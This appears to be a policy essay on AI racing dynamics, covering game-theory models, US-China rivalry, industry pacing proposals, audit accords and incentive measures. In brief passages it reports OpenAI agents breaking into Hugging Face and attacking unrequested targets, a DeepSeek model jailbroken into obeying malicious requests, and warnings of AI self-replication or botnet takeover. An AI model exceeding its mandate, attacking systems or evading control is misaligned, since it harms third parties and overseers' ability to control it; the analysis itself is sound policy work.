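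Some developers have shown more restraint than the harshest models predict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no developer holds back alone, yet OpenAI did so in August at a cost it described as great, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. In the 2013 model, the runner-up drops all its precautions when information is public, but Moonshot did not. Stafford and colleagues' model can explain Moonshot's behavior, because in that model a developer too far behind to win has no reason to gamble. A model in which only money matters would also not easily explain why companies facing much the same market differ so widely. The Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, but gave xAI and Meta only a D. These grades are a rough guide, because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and its grades reflect published policies more than testing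 time.

This evidence can't test the other predictions. The models differ on whether more competitors make the industry more dangerous, but since 2022 the number of competitors, the power of their systems and the money at stake have all grown together, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. No developer has faced a decision about a release that it clearly understood might cause a catastrophe. The known cases are also a biased sample, because unhappy employees leak stories about haste and companies announce their own pauses, but a test that managers quietly shortened without anyone objecting goes unrecorded.

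A fairer test would cover every major release and record how long the developer tested the model, how much the model had changed since the last version, and how close the nearest rival was at the time. If rivalry shortens testing, models with a rival close behind should have been tested for less time than models that changed by a similar amount but had no close rival. Most of that information is in the companies' internal records, so the study would need either their cooperation or a government that could require disclosure.

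## Competition between the United States and China

American officials who refuse to slow AI development usually cite China as the reason. Game-theory models of racing and restraint would best fit this rivalry if the two countries wanted the same prize, were roughly level, knew each other's progress and could gain speed by giving up safety. In practice, the countries are close in published models but far apart in computing power, and their official plans emphasise different goals.

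### American policy

The main American document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), is titled "Winning the Race". In it, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The introduction, which the Center for a New American Security's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with its researchers' comments, says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. A country could gain these advantages without building AGI first if most of the world used its chips and models.

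*America's AI Action Plan* includes policies to remove "onerous regulation", build data centres and power plants, and export American AI to allies. It also includes research into controlling AI and better ways to evaluate it. The government would help developers discover that a system was dangerous, but the plan contains no general rule against releasing it.

Supporters see this as a correction to the Biden administration's approach, which the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls "fear-based" and "over-regulatory". Their argument has some merit, because rules that delay useful products also delay their benefits, and a country whose companies fall behind has less influence over the standards that others follow.

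Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Defenders argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This argument makes sense if the two countries are competing for market share, but much less sense if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world.

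Export controls can raise safety by widening the leader's lead and lower it by increasing the runner-up's enmity. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If controls raised the US lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety would stay at 0.6.

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 with both fear of China and doubt about the danger. On 13 September he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that the government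 already had tremendous power over AI companies.

Trump's policy is weaker evidence for the racing argument than it first appears, because a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to slow down even if China is far behind. In the racing models, competitors cut safety despite knowing that this adds danger.

### Chinese policy

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using the technology. Its targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields including industry, science, health care and government. It sets no deadline for AGI. The city of Beijing published measures to promote "general" AI in 2023, but the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose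 models like those already on sale.

Under rules in force since August 2023, Chinese developers must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration, so the process evidently did not keep many products off the market. Much of the process concerns political and social content, and the rules exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so a lab could run a dangerous model internally without breaking the rules.

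China's cybersecurity standards committee warned in a 2024 safety framework that AI might replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, so they show that officials have considered the danger but not that they would accept a delay to avoid it.

Some Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. DeepSeek, which makes a widely used family of open-weight models, has aimed to build AGI since it began. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence.

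These companies' safety records are mixed. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from its training data. But the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F and Anthropic a C+ in its July 2025 index. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. It could reflect haste, a smaller safety team or different priorities.

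### How far behind China is

Most published estimates put the lag in months. The table converts each estimate into a ratio of time horizons, using METR's finding that horizons double every 3.6 months and assuming China follows the same path as the United States.

| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag | American horizon divided by Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public proprietary models (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 |
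| Chinese models and the American frontier, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | January 2026 | 7 months | 3.8 |

The two estimates use different tests, and one is an average over several years, so the smaller figure isn't evidence that China has been catching up. Both leave out unreleased models. If American companies' internal models are further ahead of their public ones than Chinese companies' are, the true gap is wider.

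The difference in computing power is larger. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters in March 2025, compared with 15% for China. However, the database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and the estimate is now more than a year and a half old.

China's models are only slightly behind American ones despite much less computing power, which suggests that China benefits from efficient methods, published research and imitation, possibly including theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" Chinese efforts to steal American companies' most advanced AI. A country that depends on copying can stay close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it.

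Neither government knows exactly how close the race is. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised investors so much in January 2025 that Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in a day. A secret Chinese project might surprise American officials just as much, or they might spend years racing against one that doesn't exist.

### Three readings of the rivalry

If both states are racing to AGI, we would expect them to concentrate chips and talent in a few projects, guard their best models closely and treat second place as intolerable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* offers some support for this on the American side, quoting a congressional advisory commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But that was only advice, and both governments have since made choices that fit this reading badly. Washington approved H200 chip sales to China,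 and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to have. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have taken every chip it could get, while one preparing for a long contest might refuse them to build up its own chip industry.

The two states could instead be racing to adopt AI across their economies. If so, they would probably spend heavily on applications, compete to supply other countries and tolerate a modest lag at the frontier. AI Plus fits this pattern very well, as do Chinese companies' open-weight releases, which help their models spread abroad. Much of the American plan fits too. This contest has no finish line, so a government gains little by skipping a month of testing, but officials still have a reason to push imperfect systems into hospitals, offices and armed forces.

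On the third reading, the race to AGI is one-sided. The United States would keep rushing regardless of what China did, and China would focus on its own economy unless American behaviour convinced it that it had to compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* comes close to this view. It concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion from Chinese policy debates.

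China's reaction to the proposed slowdown is hard to interpret. Scribner quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who said that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. A state racing to AGI might have welcomed an American pause as a chance to catch up. But China might also have objected because Amodei's argument treated it as the threat, or because it suspected the slowdown would come with tighter chip controls.

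The second reading explains most of what the two governments have done so far, though the first explains more of what American leaders say. But if adopting AI requires ever more capable models, a government that cares only about its factories will fund much of the same research as one that wants AGI.

### From national rivalry to a company's release

Regulation is the best-supported link between the two states' rivalry and a company's decision to release a model. Bessent said the United States could not pause because China refused to, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a related argument in August 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If such arguments prevent a common rule, each company has to decide alone whether to delay a release.

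Even here, the effect of the argument is uncertain. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI. Congress also spent years debating privacy and social media without passing comprehensive laws, so it might not have regulated AI even if China had no AI industry. And while the absence of a rule permits a company to release an untested system, the company still needs a motive to do so, such as fear of a commercial rival.

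Government purchases could provide such a motive. The Action Plan calls for faster adoption across the government and the military, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum is about a quarter of one percent of what Anthropic raised from investors in November 2026, so the money alone is unlikely to determine when a company releases a model. The government has stronger tools. After a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could discourage other companies from limiting how the military uses their models. It also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Scribner, although the administration says it wants to win the race.

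Companies sometimes cite Chinese competition when they speed up. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese launch changed an American company's schedule, but it does not show that OpenAI cut any tests. Altman was also reacting to a competing product, as Google had reacted to ChatGPT.

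The documented cases of weaker or shorter testing, at Google in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025, involved competition with American rivals. Nobody has produced an internal document showing that a developer dropped a particular precaution because its government feared China. Such a document might be classified, or it might never have existed because the companies already had enough reason to hurry.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

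In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrow limit on AI, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government conceded much, since neither wanted to give up that control.

Wider talks resumed during trade negotiations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

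The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound more ambitious than they are. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese State Council calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. At the summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes.

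Both governments expected another exchange in November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Neither government has announced that the dialogue led it to limit the training or release of AI systems.

An incident channel between the United States and China could still help if an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, because officials could explain, before the other country retaliated, that they had not ordered the attack. They could also use the channel to warn each other about a failure that might affect both countries' systems. The channel would do little to relieve the fear of losing a race, because a country can report accidents promptly while keeping its progress secret.

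### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI able to improve itself without human direction could bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. It would have four guardrails:

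1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves beneficial purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first and third guardrails apply directly to unverified AI. The compact would work as a common rule if governments required developers to demonstrate human control to independent experts before releasing a system. If governments only endorsed the principle, a developer could sign up without changing its release date. The proposal does not specify which approach governments would take, and it includes no limit on the pace of development and no penalties. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards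 before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has pitched Britain as an "honest broker". The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, so he may well get them to endorse general principles again. But that declaration did not visibly slow either country. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

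Britain will also seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This protects British companies from being the only ones to slow down, but it means that the country proposing the rule has not yet shown that it would accept the disadvantages of following it.

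## Attempts at mutual restraint and measures that change the incentive

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own speed. By December they had signed an agreement about audits, and one of them had delayed a training run.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

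He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's.
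2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need rivals to take part. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei within hours. Their agreement is weak evidence that they would slow down, because even in a prisoner's dilemma each player wants the others to hold back.

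### An accord on audits

On 29 September, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls in the two-page text:

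1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

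The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law but creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also supports a rapid expansion of data centres and plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

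In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Its audits could still make labs devote more of their computing power to safety. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 10%, racing labs would raise their share for capability research from 50% to 59%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. A safety share of 25% would lower the probability to 54%, though racing labs would then have no computing power left for customers. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share would lower it to 4%.

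An agreement can therefore be worth having even if it does not reduce competition. A fall from 75% to 54% would be a large gain, but nobody knows whether the Accord's audits will make companies increase safety spending by close to the amount needed to achieve it.

### A delayed training run and a proposed ceiling

Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, which slightly slows the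 process of AI building better AI.

Amodei presented these steps as a demonstration of principles he wants written into law. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a managed pace of frontier development, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and other companies don't wait.

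On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower scores. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

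Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could use it to keep racing.

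### What one company's restraint achieves

Suppose one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the share a common rule would set. The other two slow only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

By Gan's formulas, a lab that holds back alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even counting the better odds that everyone survives. If the same rule applied to every lab, its expected payoff would more than triple.

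The 27% figure understates the lab's contribution in one respect. In terms of cumulative hazard instead of probability, one lab achieves about 40% of what the common rule does. When the hazard is very high, removing part of it lowers the probability of disaster only modestly. If a second lab then cut the hazard by the same amount, the probability would fall further than it did the first time.

Rivals might also respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. When one lab holds back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a disaster. But the contest between them also becomes tighter, which makes speed more valuable. With three labs, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has without it, and with four labs, more than eight times.

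A lab loses much less from a short delay. In the model, a racing lab has already chosen the speed at which the danger of going slightly faster balances the advantage, so it loses very little by arriving a few weeks later. Its rivals gain from the added safety. If one of the three labs arrived six weeks late, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. Anthropic's delay is therefore compatible with self-interest, though it probably postpones the company's arrival by much less than six weeks.

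These calculations leave out setting an example for rivals, which is central to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei thinks rivals copy practices that attract recruits, so he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that setting an example works better for a company in the lead, but that leading also accelerates the field.

The adoption of embedded evaluators offers some support for his account. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI announced its own about two months later. But the Accord and the break-in at Hugging Face also gave OpenAI reasons to invite evaluators, and letting them in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a training run.

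A delay can also help outsiders if the company uses it to develop safety methods and publishes them. In Gan's model, slowing down gives a lab time to learn about safety, but its rivals can't use what it learns.

A company that follows a rule voluntarily can show lawmakers that the rule is feasible. But voluntary restraint may also have made binding rules look less urgent, since Trump cited AI companies' willingness to police themselves while resisting new safety laws.

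### Changing the incentive

The table compares measures that act on the contest for the prize or on the hazard externality in Gan's model. It assumes each measure works perfectly.

| Change to the baseline | Capability research, share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab holds back | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Two labs compete instead of three | 11% | 53% |
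| The prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 49% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3% | 33% |
| Every lab publishes every capability finding at once | 0.06% | 6% |
| A common rule sets every lab's research share | 0.06% | 6% |

The order of the rows depends on Gan's assumptions, especially about the level of danger.

A common rule on speed leaves every lab's chance of winning unchanged, but it has to last. A delay of at most 12 months lowers the risk only to 47%. The rule also needs good monitoring, because a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning just as it would without a rule.

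Regulators also have to choose what to limit. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. A cap on the size of training runs could therefore leave a company free to race by improving its algorithms.

**Sharing the winner's gains.** Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the two-lab example, if the winner gives 37 to the loser, first place is worth 63 instead of 100 and second place is worth 57 instead of 20. Each lab then does slightly better by testing, whatever its rival does. If the winner gives the money to charity instead, it has to give away 78 to produce the same result. Unless the labs also value what the charity does, paying the loser takes much less money because it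 raises the value of second place as well as lowering that of first.

Bova and colleagues found that firms benefit from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of scenarios, and that they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. But the promise has to be credible, and a winner that dominates its rivals may be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

In Tan's preemption example, the motive to deploy first disappears once the follower gets about 44% of the prize. But it remains if a player thinks its rival's system is only 70% safe. Even with an equal split, that player then expects −70 from deploying first and −115 from following. Sharing the prize therefore doesn't help much if developers are racing because they distrust the safety of each other's systems.

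Liability makes a lab pay for the harm it causes, which addresses the hazard externality but does not change the prize. In the two-lab example, a lab would prefer to test if it expected to pay more than 700 for a disaster, but that is far more than it could ever pay.

Compulsory insurance could make a lab pay for the risk before release. A disaster would cost outsiders 1,000, so a fair premium for a system with a 5% risk is 50. A lab that hopes to earn 100 can pay that, but it would rather test the system and avoid the charge. This works only if the insurer can tell a tested system from an untested one and can pay if the disaster happens. No insurer could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, and premiums might be far too low if nobody knew the true risk. A developer that expects lawsuits also has a reason not to keep records of the dangers it finds.

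A merger removes a competitor and makes the combined company bear more of the danger it creates. If all of Gan's labs merged, the combined lab would have the same reason to wait as an industry under a common rule. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter: if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

That promise depends on agreement about who is close and who is safety-conscious. A partial merger can reduce safety. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so if the second and third companies merge and halve that lead, they may halve the leader's safety too. A complete merger would give one company sole control of advanced AI, an outcome many people in the industry fear.

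**Open publication.** If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so a lab that speeds up faces the full danger of doing so. Gan finds that labs then slow to the pace a common rule would set, without being ordered to.

The result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. If one lab's findings came out three months late, its odds against each rival would be about 25% better than even, and some of the competition would return. Labs could also keep some of their research private. Gan also assumes that three labs sharing everything advance no faster than one lab working alone at the same research share. Real researchers learn from each other's work, so partial openness might speed up the industry without removing the reason to race. Published findings would also reach people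 who want to misuse them.

Rivals find it hard to sustain restraint when they can't see each other's progress, which outside evaluators working inside a company can reveal. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

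Evaluators do little to slow a race unless there is a commitment for them to check. They also need to report breaches fast enough for rivals to respond. Companies most want to redact the most commercially sensitive facts, such as how quickly an unreleased model is improving. The Accord doesn't require companies to make audit results public, so a good result may not reassure a competitor.

### Competition law

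Companies that negotiate a common rule among themselves can look like a cartel. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

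The subscribers have a real interest here, because a slowdown makes them wait longer for better products. Gan's payoffs don't include this harm. But matching public statements are not ordinarily enough to prove a conspiracy, and competitors already set technical standards together in many industries. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards work instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan also thinks the law could treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

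Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make safety talks less risky, though companies might still hesitate to agree on a speed limit. A law that set the limit would largely avoid the problem, since companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other.

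### Protecting the companies in front

Trent writes that Amodei's idea of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting Anthropic from competitors. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He thinks the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself.

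A slowdown can protect the leader or help its rivals, depending on its form. A rule that makes every step take twice as long would extend a three-month lead to six months, while a ceiling on capability that stops the leader for three months would let its rival catch up. Amodei, whose company ranked first in late November, asked for speed limits, and OpenAI, which ranked second, proposed ceilings. Each proposal would favor the company it came from, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to have someone else write the rule.

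Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the charge that it only wants protection from competitors, because a company with that aim would have little reason to stop first. It is not strong evidence if the delay set the company back only a few days. Audits and evaluators could burden new companies more than rich ones, but lawmakers could avoid this by exempting developers far from the frontier. In most of the racing models, fewer competitors would mean less danger, so people who object to protecting incumbents may be more concerned about concentrated power than about the effect on safety.

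### Rivals outside the agreement

All six companies that signed the Accord are American. Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had dismissed such cooperation, despite progress at his summit with Xi. A limit that binds only American companies could therefore let Chinese developers catch up.

Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, but he also wants an extra year or two for alignment. Published estimates of China's lag range from about three to seven months. If China kept its present pace, American companies could not wait a full year and stay ahead.

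American developers could slow down for longer without losing their lead if Chinese developers slowed down too. Tighter export controls, which Amodei supports, might slow Chinese developers, but could also make an agreement with their government harder to reach. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would also slow them, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.
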